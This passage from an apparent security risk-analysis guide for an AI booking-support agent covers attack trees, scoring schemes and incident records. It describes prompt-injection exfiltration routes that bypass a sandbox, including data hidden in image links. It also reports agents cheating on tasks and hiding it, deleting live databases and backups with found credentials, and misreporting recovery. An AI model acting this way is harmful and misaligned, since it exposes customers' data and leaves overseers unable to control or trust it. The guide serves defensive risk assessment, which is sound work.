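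In one scenario, a customer with little technical skill steals other customers' data by hiding instructions in an attachment to a support email. The attacker must get the agent to follow the instructions and get the data out of the system. The table shows three routes the data could take out and how the controls affect them.

| Route out | No controls | Sandbox | Sandbox, recipient allow-list and cleaned output |
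|---|---|---|---|
| A command that uploads the data | Open | Blocked | Blocked |
| An email | Open | Open | Blocked |
| An image link in a Telegram message | Open | Open | Blocked |
| **Risk score** | **9** | **9** | **3** |

The sandbox, an isolated container with no network access, does not change the score because the tool that sends messages runs outside it, as the data flow diagram shows. The third route also bypasses the sandbox. The agent puts customer data into the web address of an image, and Telegram sends that address to the attacker's server when it automatically loads the image.

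An allow-list restricts who can receive email, and cleaning the output removes suspicious links from the agent's messages. With both in place, the second objective becomes hard to achieve and the score falls to 3. The first objective stays easy because the developer wants the agent to read customers' email.

The score of 3 may be too optimistic. The attacker is a customer, so his address could well be on the allow-list, and the agent could include everyone's data in its reply to him. The booking firm would have the same problem with a list of its 12,000 customers. It needs a rule about whose data goes to whom, such as the login link that limits each lookup to the customer's own bookings.

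### A mistake that cancels paid bookings

Another of the nine scenarios involves no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings that are more than 90 days old. The agent writes a database command that doesn't filter for unpaid bookings, so it cancels paid bookings of that age too. Customers get cancellation notices, and the payment software tries to refund them.

The tree again has two branches, and both conditions must hold for the loss to occur. The agent has to make such a mistake, which Van hamme and colleagues rate as moderately likely, and the mistake has to take effect, which is highly likely because nothing restricts what the agent can change. The less likely branch sets the overall likelihood at moderate (2), so the risk is 2 × 3 = 6. If the agent's database account can only read, the second branch becomes unlikely and the risk falls to 1 × 3 = 3.

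Entry-by-entry mapping can easily miss this scenario. In the crosswalk of all 17 threats, the typical actions for H3 (bookings changed or deleted without a valid request) involve an attacker or an overly broad permission. In this scenario, the request is genuine and the agent needs permission to cancel bookings. The analyst finds it quickly if she starts from the bookings and asks what could make them wrong.

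A read-only account is a drastic remedy because it would also stop the agent from cancelling the unpaid bookings, which the developer wanted it to do. To use one, the booking firm would have to give up `update_booking`. Van hamme and colleagues also suggest holding each change until a person confirms it, but give no score for this. The booking firm's software could tell a member of staff that a request will cancel 412 bookings, 390 of them paid, which she would find easier to judge than a database command.

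The fall from 6 to 3 also depends on how the researchers chose the impact rating. They rated deliberate corruption of the database as high impact and accidental corruption as moderate, but used the highest rating across all sources for each scenario. With the moderate rating, the risk would fall from 4 to 2. The high rating seems fairer to the customers, who lose their holiday whether the cancellation was deliberate or accidental.

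### Where MATRA can understate risk

The rule counts only the easiest vector, so it gives the same result for one route as for ten equally easy ones. Suppose customer records could leave the booking firm by three routes, each with an independent 30% chance of success. An attacker who tried all three would have a 66% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7³), but the rule would give 30%.

Across objectives, the rule can instead overestimate the attacker's chance of success. If two independent objectives each had a 50% chance, the attacker would achieve both 25% of the time, but the rule would give 50%. The two objectives in a data theft are probably not independent, because an agent that has accepted a stranger's instructions is likely to carry out all of them. In that case the rule is about right across objectives, but its error within each objective remains.

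Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may understate risk when several moderate paths interact. They recommend also looking at the full attack surface, meaning every feasible vector. Doing so shows that the sandbox closed one route, even though the score stayed at 9.

Starting from assets can hide risk too. The case study treats poisoned memory as an impact and rates it moderate. But a note planted in memory can lead to the theft of customer data, which the same study rates high. In STPA, the analyst would treat poisoned memory as a cause and ask what somebody could lose because of it.

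Some losses are missing from the case study. Its impact table marks accidental disclosure from the customer database as not applicable, although the agent can read the whole database and writes to customers. The booking agent made this kind of disclosure when it told one guest about another's disability. None of the nine scenarios covers unanswered support email. However, the study lists the platform's users as an asset, which led the researchers to a scenario in which the agent sends customers phishing messages. Phishing was hard to place under any of the booking firm's four hazards.

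### How often agents misbehave unprompted

To assess causes that don't involve an attacker, the analyst needs some idea of how often agents go wrong on their own. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives more of the results and explains that cheating includes fooling the scoring system, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary.

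| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished the task without reporting the deletion. The booking agent would do much the same if it closed difficult requests to keep its inbox short.

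The gap between the best and worst models is large enough to matter when the firm chooses one, but small differences mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, and Faisal reports a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The test doesn't measure honest mistakes. An agent that leaves "unpaid" out of a command isn't cheating, so the firm shouldn't treat 0.8% as the chance that Astra will do harm without an attacker.

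A model's rate of cheating can also change with its situation. MATRA gives each accidental cause an "inherent" likelihood, but the agents that Vaid tested cheated far more often after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. The analyst should therefore record the conditions behind each estimate, including what the agent can see of earlier work, and revise the estimate when those conditions change.

She also can't rely on the agent to report its own misbehaviour. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) describes cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. The models often didn't admit it when questioned afterwards.

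User reports are useful for finding causes to consider, but they are a poor guide to frequency. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 unverified incidents from public posts, which a language model sorted into categories. They include 622 destructive actions and 237 cases of unauthorised access. The analyst can't turn these numbers into rates because there is no count of the occasions when agents behaved well.

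### Tables of user harms and insurance cover

Two other schemes link threats to harm without building trees. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, matches security failures with the harm users could suffer. For example, it links memory poisoning to unsafe decisions based on false history. In STPA, such a decision would be an unsafe action rather than a loss, so the analyst would still have to work out who loses what.

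The framework includes harm without an attacker. In one example, a user asks an agent to plan the day efficiently, and it cancels a doctor's appointment to make more time for work. But the framework's priority table is too general for the booking firm. It places tool calls with wrong details in the lowest impact group, but one wrong number could book rooms for 500 guests.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines who would pay for harm by comparing 55 threats, including all ten entries in OWASP's agentic Top 10, with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Insurers had taken a public position on only 461 of the 1,430 combinations. Of those, 53% were claims of cover, 20% were exclusions and the rest were unclear. The study relies mainly on public materials such as product pages and press reports, so a firm would have to read its own contract to know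 what it would be paid.

They point out that threats which look alike to a security specialist can fall under different policies. Suppose the booking firm pays an invalid €900 refund. The firm might claim under its crime policy if a stranger deceived the manager, or under its cyber policy if hidden instructions deceived the agent. The loss is the same either way, so the firm couldn't tell which policy to check from a list of losses alone. It can show its insurer the causal scenarios and ask about each.

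The insurance study also considers agents that, like the booking agent, hold private data, read untrusted content and can send messages to outsiders. Leung and colleagues found no product that clearly covered or excluded this combination, and they advise removing one of the three before relying on insurance. A payout could cover the firm's financial loss, but it couldn't undo the disclosure of a guest's disability. The most practical choice for the booking firm would be to limit the private data the agent can look up, because the agent has to read and answer email to run a support inbox.

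### When to stop

An analyst could work backwards forever, so she needs a stopping rule. She can stop when every loss has at least one cause that involves an attacker and at least one that doesn't, and every applicable catalogue entry appears in the analysis.

The first half of the rule is stronger if she applies it to each of the booking agent's six links between a hazard and a loss. Otherwise a planted refund rule and an honest refund mistake would satisfy it for L1, and she might never consider what a missed hotel deadline costs the firm.

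| Link | Cause with an attacker | Cause without an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| H1 to L2 | Hidden text gets records sent to a stranger (T2, T3, T6) | The agent confuses two customers with the same surname |
| H2 to L1 | The agent pays under a planted refund rule (T1) | It pays under a cancellation deadline it invented (T5) |
| H3 to L1 | A stranger's email turns one guest into 500 (T2) | The agent reads "2 3-year-olds" as 23 children |
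| H3 to L3 | An impostor cancels a trip (T9) | The agent cancels paid bookings along with unpaid ones |
| H4 to L1 | An attacker uses up the quota of calls, and a cancellation misses the hotel's deadline (T4) | The agent closes a difficult cancellation request unanswered (T7) |
| H4 to L3 | A stranger "withdraws" a customer's request to move her trip (T9) | The booking system times out, and nobody tries again |

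If a cell stays empty, she writes down why. An empty cell in the right-hand column is worth checking again, because the catalogue is less helpful there.

For the second half of the rule, she compares the table with the 14 entries that apply to the booking agent when it works alone. Six are missing from the table: T8, T10, T11, T15, T16 and T17. Following the crosswalk, she adds T10 and T15 to the row for H2, T11 and T17 to the row for H1, and T16 to the rows for H3. T8 is already in the hazard log as a gap in the evidence.

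An analysis that follows the rule can still be incomplete. Van hamme and colleagues warn that an attack tree is only as complete as the analyst's knowledge and the catalogues she consults. They add that the tree makes it easier to locate gaps that appear later. When ATLAS publishes a new way to get data out of an agent, for example, the analyst can go straight to the routes under H1 and check whether the existing controls block it.

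## Rating severity by tool reach and reversibility

By now the analyst has more unsafe actions than the firm can fix at once, so she has to decide which to deal with first. She can't use a catalogue to rank them, because a threat entry has no severity of its own. Suppose a stranger sends two agents the same email, which contains a hidden instruction to pay him €180. One agent can only look up train times, so the worst it can do is write him an odd reply, but the other is the booking agent, which can pay him. The threat is T6 (goal manipulation) in both cases, and the difference in harm comes from the tools.

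### How AIVSS scores a flaw

OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) builds on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scale from 0 to 10 for software flaws. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the latest version of AIVSS, 0.8, to 19 March 2026. A CVSS base score reflects how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw and how much harm it does to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems. OWASP then adds an "uplift" for the features that make an agent more dangerous than ordinary software.

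To calculate the uplift, the assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten amplification factors.

| Factor | An agent scores 1 if it... | Booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts on live systems without human approval | 1 |
| Tools | Has broad, high-authority tools | 0.5 |
| Language | Plans and calls tools from ordinary-language instructions | 1 |
| Context | Acts on many signals from its surroundings | 0.5 |
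| Non-determinism | Varies widely in its response to the same input | 1 |
| Opacity | Leaves no way to trace why it acted | 1 |
| Persistence | Keeps memory across sessions | 1 |
| Identity | Can take on different roles as it works | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Works in a complex group of agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | Can change its own tools or write and run code | 0 |

The booking agent, working alone, scores 6 out of 10. Another assessor might give it 1 for tools, since `send_email` accepts any address. The total goes into this formula:

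```
uplift = (10 − CVSS base) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS  = (CVSS base + uplift) × mitigation factor
```

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.5 if nobody has reported one. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or missing controls, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. Scores from 4.0 are Medium, from 7.0 High and from 9.0 Critical.

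In one of OWASP's worked examples, a disgruntled employee plants false content in the document store that a public relations agent searches, and the agent leaks internal data. The base score is 5.8 and the factors add up to 7.5. The uplift is (10 − 5.8) × 0.75 × 0.97, or about 3.1, which brings the final score to 8.9 (High) with no mitigation.

### Testing the formula

An earlier version of AIVSS instead averaged the base score and the sum of the factors, then applied the threat multiplier. The table compares the two formulas for three invented cases, each with a multiplier of 0.97 and no mitigation.

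| Case | CVSS base | Factors | Earlier formula | Version 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe flaw, simple agent | 9.4 | 1 | 5.0 (Medium) | 9.5 (Critical) |
| Mild flaw, powerful agent | 2.1 | 9 | 5.4 (Medium) | 9.0 (Critical) |
| Severe flaw, powerful agent | 9.4 | 9 | 8.9 (High) | 9.9 (Critical) |

Averaging lowered the score of a severe flaw when the agent was simple. If an attacker can take over the server, it makes little difference that the agent running there has no memory and works alone. Version 0.8 fixes this because the uplift can only add to the base score.

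The new formula does not distinguish well between serious cases. Seven of OWASP's ten worked examples are rated Critical, and OWASP advises assessors to treat scores in the same band as equivalent, so a firm with those ten problems could not use the scores to rank the seven.

The tools factor also has surprisingly little effect on the score. In OWASP's example of goal manipulation, an attacker gradually steers an assistant into giving inaccurate answers. The assistant scores 0 for tools, but the result is still 7.1 (High). If it had broad, high-authority tools and nothing else changed, the score would rise only to 7.8. In practice, the assessor would also raise the CVSS base score, because the attacker could do more damage. But most of the difference in severity between a wrong answer and a wrong payment would then come from the base score, and the tools factor would still have the same weight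 as opacity.

Strong mitigation multiplies a score by 0.67. This lowers even the maximum score of 10 to 6.7, so no flaw with strong controls can rate above Medium. OWASP describes the 0.67 factor as provisional and open to review.

The AIVSS formula doesn't account for reversibility. None of the ten factors covers whether anyone can undo an action, and the standard format for AIVSS reports has no field for it. Yet OWASP's description of tool misuse includes an agent that takes "clear cache" to mean deleting the root directory, which irreversibly destroys data.

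CVSS has a supplemental metric called Recovery, with the values automatic, user and irrecoverable (Rapid7, 2023). Supplemental metrics don't change the score (INCIBE, *CVSS V4.0*). In an earlier version of AIVSS, OWASP suggested reporting Recovery beside the score to show how hard it would be to clean a poisoned memory or undo a chain of actions. But Recovery concerns whether a system can resume working after an attack. It would not reflect the harm if the booking agent emailed every customer's record to a stranger, because the email system would still work.

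### Two scales the analyst can fill in

The booking firm can get a more useful order by rating each unsafe action on two scales. The first is tool reach, which is how many people, how many records or how much money a tool can affect before someone stops it:

```
reach = effect of one call × calls per day × days until someone stops it
```

The analyst can usually get the first two numbers from the developers. She has to ask who would notice and when to get the third. The levels below suit a firm with 12,000 customers, and a bank would set them much higher.

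| Level | Tool reach |
|---|---|
| 1 | One customer, or up to €200 |
| 2 | Up to 100 customers, or up to €5,000 |
| 3 | Up to 1,000 customers, or up to €50,000 |
| 4 | More than that |

If the number of customers and the amount of money give different levels, the higher one counts.

The second scale, reversibility, rates how fully and how quickly the firm can undo the action, and at what cost. A higher level means the action is harder to undo.

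| Level | Reversibility |
|---|---|
| 1 | The firm can undo everything within a day at little cost |
| 2 | It can undo most of it, but a small part is lost or takes days to repair |
| 3 | It can undo only some of it, or depends on other people's cooperation |
| 4 | It can't undo it |

Incident records rarely help with this scale, so the analyst has to ask the finance and IT staff. She should also ask when they last tried the remedy, since a backup that nobody has ever restored may not work.

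### Rating three actions

An attacker plants a note falsely stating that every customer who complains is owed €180. The agent pays 40 refunds a day, and the manager sees none because they are below the €200 review threshold. The finance team notices after three days, when the total has reached €21,600 (40 × €180 × 3). The firm can ask the 120 customers to return the money, but some will refuse or not answer. The action rates 3 for both reach and reversibility.

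Hidden text in an email causes the agent to look up the records of all 12,000 customers and send them to an outside address. All the records go out in one message, so noticing quickly doesn't help. The firm can warn its customers and ask the recipient to delete the data, but it can't recall the email or check whether the recipient made a copy. The action rates 4 on both the reach and reversibility scales.

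A staff member asks the agent to clear out old bookings, and it also deletes all 3,000 current ones. The firm notices the same evening and restores the database from the nightly backup, but loses up to a day of customers' new bookings and changes. If 50 bookings are lost, staff can probably rebuild most of them from payment records and confirmation emails. The deletion rates 4 for reach and 2 for reversibility.

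The last rating assumes that the deletions affected only the firm's database and that the firm noticed them quickly. If each deletion also cancelled a hotel room, the backup would restore the booking record but not the room, which the hotel may have sold to somebody else. If the firm took a week to notice, restoring the backup would lose that week's bookings. If either assumption is false, the analyst should change the rating from 2 to 3.

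The emailed records come first, because no other action is worse on either scale. The refunds and the deletion are harder to order, since each is worse than the other on one scale. The levels are only ranks, so their products (9 for the refunds and 8 for the deletion) mean little. It is better to compare the harm that remains after the firm has done all it can. If half the customers pay the money back, the refunds still cost €10,800, whereas the deletion leaves a few bookings that staff can't rebuild. The analyst therefore puts the refunds second. A firm that cared more about the lost holidays could reverse the order, as long as it recorded the reason.

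### The same actions ranked by threat name

OWASP intends assessors to score each flaw in their own system, but a team short of time might copy the scores from OWASP's worked examples instead. The table shows what would happen if it did.

| Action | Threat behind it | OWASP's example score | Rank by name | Rank by reach and reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookings deleted | Tool misuse | 9.9 | 1 | 3 |
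| Wrong refunds | Memory manipulation | 8.9 | 2 | 2 |
| Records sent to a stranger | Goal manipulation | 7.1 | 3 | 1 |

The order is reversed, so the firm would start with the deletion, which it can mostly repair, and leave the disclosure until last. Another analyst could reasonably file the disclosure under tool misuse instead, since the agent misused `send_email`. That would move the disclosure from last place to joint first, although what happened to the customers would be the same.

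Rankings of threat names are also inconsistent. The AIVSS document lists its ten risks in order of expert-judged severity, with tool misuse first and goal manipulation last. A December 2025 survey of contributors, in an appendix to the same document, puts access control violations first and goal manipulation in the top three. Cascading failures are third on the main list but near the bottom of the survey.

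Threats also change rank between editions of a catalogue. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, reports that "excessive agency" rose from sixth to third in OWASP's 2026 list for language-model applications. The rise may reflect a real change across the industry, but the booking agent's five tools stayed the same.

### How limits change a rating

Ratings based on reach show the firm what it gains from a limit. The table applies one limit to each of the three actions.

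| Action | Limit | Reach | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds | At most €1,000 a day in total | €21,600 → €2,700 (3 → 2) | 3 |
| Records sent to a stranger | Each lookup returns only the logged-in customer's bookings | 12,000 people → 1 (4 → 1) | 4 |
| Bookings deleted | Staff confirm any deletion after the first 20 in a day | 3,000 bookings → 20 (4 → 2) | 2 |

With a daily limit of €1,000, the agent can pay five refunds of €180 a day, or €2,700 over three days. The limit has to apply to all refunds together, because a limit per customer would still let the agent pay 40 different customers. Refund requests beyond the limit should go to the manager, so that valid claims don't have to wait on a day when a hotel floods.

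Lowering the manager's approval threshold to €100 would be less useful here because it would send her 40 more requests a day, making T10 (too many requests to check) more likely.

How much a limit on recipients reduces reach depends on the attack. If the agent sent a fake payment demand to every customer, a cap of 50 different recipients a day would reduce the reach from 12,000 people to 50 for each day the attack went unnoticed. The same cap would not reduce the number of records stolen, because the stranger needs only one email to one address. The table therefore includes a limit on what the agent can look up.

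To make an action more reversible, the firm needs a delay or a better way to undo it, because none of the three limits changes reversibility. It could hold refunds until the evening so that somebody can still cancel them, or back up the database every hour so that restoring it after a deletion loses at most an hour of bookings. But delays can also cause harm, since a cancellation held overnight could miss the hotel's deadline (H4).

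The email row also shows a weakness in the reach scale, which measures how many people are affected but not how badly. A single record can reveal a woman's travel dates to a violent ex-husband. The analyst should mark any action that could put someone in physical danger and keep it near the top of the list, even at level 1.

### Published tiering schemes

Some schemes sort agents or flaws into a few tiers instead of giving a score. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility and "blast radius", which is close to tool reach. A single 3 puts the agent in the high-risk tier, as does full autonomy. This prevents low ratings on other dimensions from hiding a dangerous feature. For example, the paper's typical decision support system averages 1.42 but rates as high risk because it may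 handle regulated data.

The scheme also calculates an average, but under the published rules the average never decides the tier. An agent is low risk only if it scores 1 on every dimension, in which case its average is also 1. A score of 2 on any dimension makes the agent at least medium risk, whatever its average.

Liu and colleagues' example of a transaction agent shows how much the rating depends on the person scoring. They describe such agents as able to execute financial actions, and their rubric assigns a 3 to "full transaction execution authority". Yet they score the example 1 for both action authority and reversibility, which makes it medium risk. By their own rubric, it should be high risk. They say their example scores are illustrative and list subjective scoring as a limitation.

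The booking agent is high risk under ARC because it can pay refunds and has long-term memory, among other reasons. It would stay high risk with all three limits in place, since it would still have long-term memory. A company with dozens of agents can therefore use ARC to decide which ones need a full hazard analysis, but the booking firm can't use it to decide which action to fix first.

CERT/CC's *AIVSS* is an unfinished draft that replaces the formula with a decision table. CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws. The table has three inputs:

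- **Exploitation:** none known, a public method, or active attacks.
- **Type of agent:** a closely supervised "copilot", a "specialist" with autonomy in one area, or a "prime mover" with broad autonomy.
- **Impact:** contained, significant or critical.

The result is one of four priorities: defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle or immediate. The booking agent is a specialist, and methods of prompt injection are public. The refunds and the deletion would probably count as significant and the stolen records as critical, but all three are rated "out-of-cycle". If attacks were under way, all three would be "immediate". The draft separates them only when no method of attack is known. It has no input for reversibility, which might have separated them in the other cases.

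### Whether to include likelihood

The two scales leave out how likely an action is, and so does ARC. MATRA multiplies likelihood by impact, and AIVSS includes likelihood through its threat multiplier.

There is a good case for including likelihood in the rating. A firm has a limited budget, and a rating based only on harm would put every irreversible action at the top, however unlikely. Attackers also favor some actions over others, since a thief can profit from wrong refunds but usually gains nothing from deleted bookings.

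Attackers respond to what the firm does. Suppose nine in ten attacks on the booking agent arrive in customers' emails and one in ten in messages from hotels. The firm blocks the first route and leaves the second open because it is rarely used. An attacker who wants the customer records will then switch to hotel messages, and the old figure of one in ten will be useless. The agent's mistakes don't shift in response to defences like this. If it misreads one email in 5,000, blocking malicious email won't make it misread more of the others.

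OWASP partly accepts this argument. Its multiplier for a flaw with a known exploit is 0.97, almost the same as for one under active attack. OWASP reasons that attacks on agents are often written in ordinary language and need little preparation, and that attackers can use AI to turn a published description into a working attack. But the multiplier drops to 0.5 when nobody has reported an exploit. In the goal manipulation example, that would lower the score from 7.1 (High) to 4.7 (Medium). Nobody is likely to publish an exploit for one holiday firm's private agent, so the lack of a report is weak evidence of safety. The analyst should use 0.97 if the general technique is known to work on similar agents.

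A reasonable compromise is to rate reach and reversibility first and use likelihood only to order actions with similar ratings. For mistakes, the firm can estimate likelihood from its own records, such as how often staff have to correct a booking. For attacks, the analyst can ask what the attacker would need. If the attacker needs only an email address, she should assume that repeated attempts will eventually succeed. An attack that needs a stolen staff password can go lower on the list, at least until she learns that a password has leaked.

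## Losses in documented agent compromises and failures

Before relying on her ratings, the analyst can compare them with incidents involving other companies' agents. She may find a loss missing from her list, or an assumption about detection or recovery that failed elsewhere. She first has to check whether each incident harmed anyone, because public accounts often mix real losses with researchers' demonstrations.

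In OWASP's launch post for the agentic Top 10, Sotiropoulos and colleagues name EchoLeak, Amazon Q and Replit among their examples and write that "these are not theoretical risks". Of these three, however, only the Replit agent destroyed somebody's data. EchoLeak was a demonstration with no known victim, and the malicious prompt in Amazon Q failed to run.

### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, distinguish realised harm from demonstrated attacks. Their registry, AIR, has 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026. They count harm as realised only if a real party suffered a consequence. An attack that works against a live product but affects nobody counts as demonstrated. The "Realized" label in MITRE ATLAS is looser because it doesn't require harm.

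The researchers built the registry by searching 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, press reports and court records. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates. Each record needed a source they could retrieve and a quotation from it. One person made or settled the labels, and a second checked them all but could see the first's decisions, so the check doesn't measure how often two people working independently would agree.

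| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Vulnerability disclosed to the supplier or public | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |

The last two rows contain 285 of the 487 records but only five cases of realised harm. In one of these, a research demonstration ran code on the machines of 16 people who hadn't consented.

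AIR also covers physical systems such as self-driving vehicles, but those records are of little use to the booking firm. The most relevant records are the 336 in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Of these, 81 involved realised harm: 44 were attacks in the wild, 34 had no attacker, and three came from disclosures or demonstrations. The 34 are a good reason to consider, for every loss, causes that don't involve an attacker. Tests often leave such causes out. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for tool-using agents, and found that every case involved an attacker.

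### Why 24% is not a failure rate

The 81 cases are 24% of the 336 records. The registry has no count of the agents in use or the tasks they completed safely, so this percentage is neither the share of agents that cause harm nor the rate at which agents fail. It also depends on who publishes. If researchers published another 100 harmless demonstrations, it would fall to 19% without any agent becoming safer. Leaving out the largest source, an independent research site, raises it to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

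The share with realised harm also rises with the agent's autonomy, from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous systems. The table, calculated from the registry's published counts, shows why this is weak evidence that autonomy causes harm.

| Autonomy shown in the event | Records | Attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 8% | 8% |
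| Copilot that needs approval | 25 | 8% | 8% |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 31% | 24% |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 56% | 54% |

The last two columns rise together. Most records about assistants come from researchers who reported a weakness, while most records about fully autonomous systems come from attacks and accidents. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group in the full registry the same mix of disclosure types, the shares became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, with no steady rise. Some of those figures depend on only one or two records, so they don't show that autonomy is harmless either.

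Kumar and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest in what they collect and how they label it, because their employer sells agent-security products. The registry's website, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), is less careful than their paper about what the counts can support. It suggests that a user could run a query to check whether goal hijacking accounts for most agent incidents in the wild, but the paper rules out using its threat codes to measure how common each threat is.

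### Several threat codes for one event

The researchers gave 451 of the records codes from OWASP's agentic Top 10, and the other 36 fell outside its scope. They assigned 964 codes, an average of 2.14 per coded record, and 350 records have more than one. An analyst who expects one threat behind each event will therefore usually be wrong. The exact average is less reliable, because automatic rules alone assigned the codes for 175 of the records.

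She can't take her severity ratings from the registry. The tools available to the agent are unknown for all 487 records, and the sources contain too little information about reversibility or financial loss for the researchers to analyse either. For 390 records, the sources don't describe how the safeguards performed. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, likewise consider existing incident reporting insufficient for understanding what went wrong with an agent.

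### Six events mapped to losses

Individual cases help the analyst more than totals because she can follow each one from threat to loss. For each case, the table gives the hazard that the same action would cause at the booking firm.

| Event | Threat entry | Unsafe action | Hazard | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | T6, ASI01 | Microsoft 365 Copilot sends a user's data to an outsider | H1 | None |
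| Amazon Q, July 2025 | T17, ASI02 | The coding assistant deletes files and cloud resources (intended by the attacker) | H3 | None |
| Replit, July 2025 | T7, ASI10 | A coding agent deletes a live database | H3 | Company data |
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | T9, ASI03 | A supplier's stolen tokens keep working | H1 | Customer data of many companies |
| Instagram, April–May 2026 | T9, ASI03 | A support tool sends password reset links to strangers | H1 | Control of up to 20,225 accounts |
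| WorkOS, October 2026 | T7, ASI10 | A test agent copies an outside company's records | None of the four | Business contacts and support records |

### Attacks with no known victim

EchoLeak was an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a worker's email and files. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the security company Aim Security found the weakness and Microsoft fixed it. The attack used a malicious email that the user didn't have to click on, although Kumar and colleagues point out that Copilot retrieved the email only when the user asked Copilot something.

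Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's statement that attackers did not access sensitive user data. The public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), rates the technical impact as "total" and exploitation as "none". That assessment dates from 14 June 2025, three days after the record appeared, so it can't rule out an attack discovered later. The analyst can cite EchoLeak as evidence that a stranger's email could cause H1, but not of how often this happens.

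The Amazon Q compromise came closer to a loss. According to *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a guide by the security company Cycode, the malicious prompt was in version 1.84.0 of an extension with more than 950,000 installations. A formatting mistake by the attacker stopped the prompt from running, so the analyst shouldn't count this as a case in which a safeguard worked. Amazon replaced the version with a clean one.

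### Deleted data and failed backups

Among losses that occur without an attacker, deletion recurs most clearly. The Replit agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when no changes were allowed, even though its user had repeatedly told it not to. Cycode adds that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and that the agent gave misleading answers about whether the data could be recovered. If the booking agent deleted bookings, the firm's IT staff should therefore check the backup themselves before deciding what they can restore.

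Similar reports followed in 2026:

- **April:** A coding agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds, as Mallett (2026) describes in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, identifies the company as PocketOS and says that the agent used a credential it had found, then deleted the backups too.
- **July:** An agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that backups restored only part of the data.
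- **September:** A coding agent allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*.
- **October:** An agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted a finished season of a television show, which then couldn't air. This comes from Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

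These are press and blog accounts, and some report unconfirmed claims, but they give the analyst reason to check one of her own ratings. She rated the deletion of 3,000 bookings as 2 for reversibility because the firm could restore them from the nightly backup. In the PocketOS case, the agent could also reach the backups. If the booking agent's database account can delete the firm's backups, or if the agent could find a password that would let it do so, the rating should be 4 until the firm moves the backups out of the agent's reach.

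Nobody can step in during a nine-second deletion, so a plan that relies on staff noticing and stopping the agent won't protect the database. The firm needs a limit that applies before the deletion runs, such as requiring staff confirmation after the first 20 bookings.

### Tokens that suppliers hold

In the Salesloft Drift theft, attackers stole tokens belonging to Drift, a sales chatbot that companies had connected to their customer databases. They used the tokens to copy data from many companies' Salesforce accounts without going through the chatbot.

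Later incidents also began with a supplier:

- Mintlify, a company that provides software documentation tools, disclosed that outsiders might have accessed credentials for its Slack agent through its supplier Composio in May 2026. It revoked the credentials associated with Composio and found no sign of a compromise in its own systems.
- Context.ai, which offers a workspace for AI agents, announced an incident affecting some consumer users in *Security Update* (2026). The Hacker News (2026) reports that a breach at the software company Vercel originated there. Vercel notified the affected parties but didn't disclose how many customers there were.

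Mintlify's case could be a near miss or an undiscovered loss, so the analyst should record it as "possible access, no known misuse" rather than as either one.

The booking firm's control structure shows the firm issuing and revoking the agent's tokens. If an outside company connects the agent to the email or payment service, that company may hold a copy of the token. The analyst should add the company to the diagram and ask who would revoke the token if the company announced a breach outside working hours.

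### A support agent that gave away accounts

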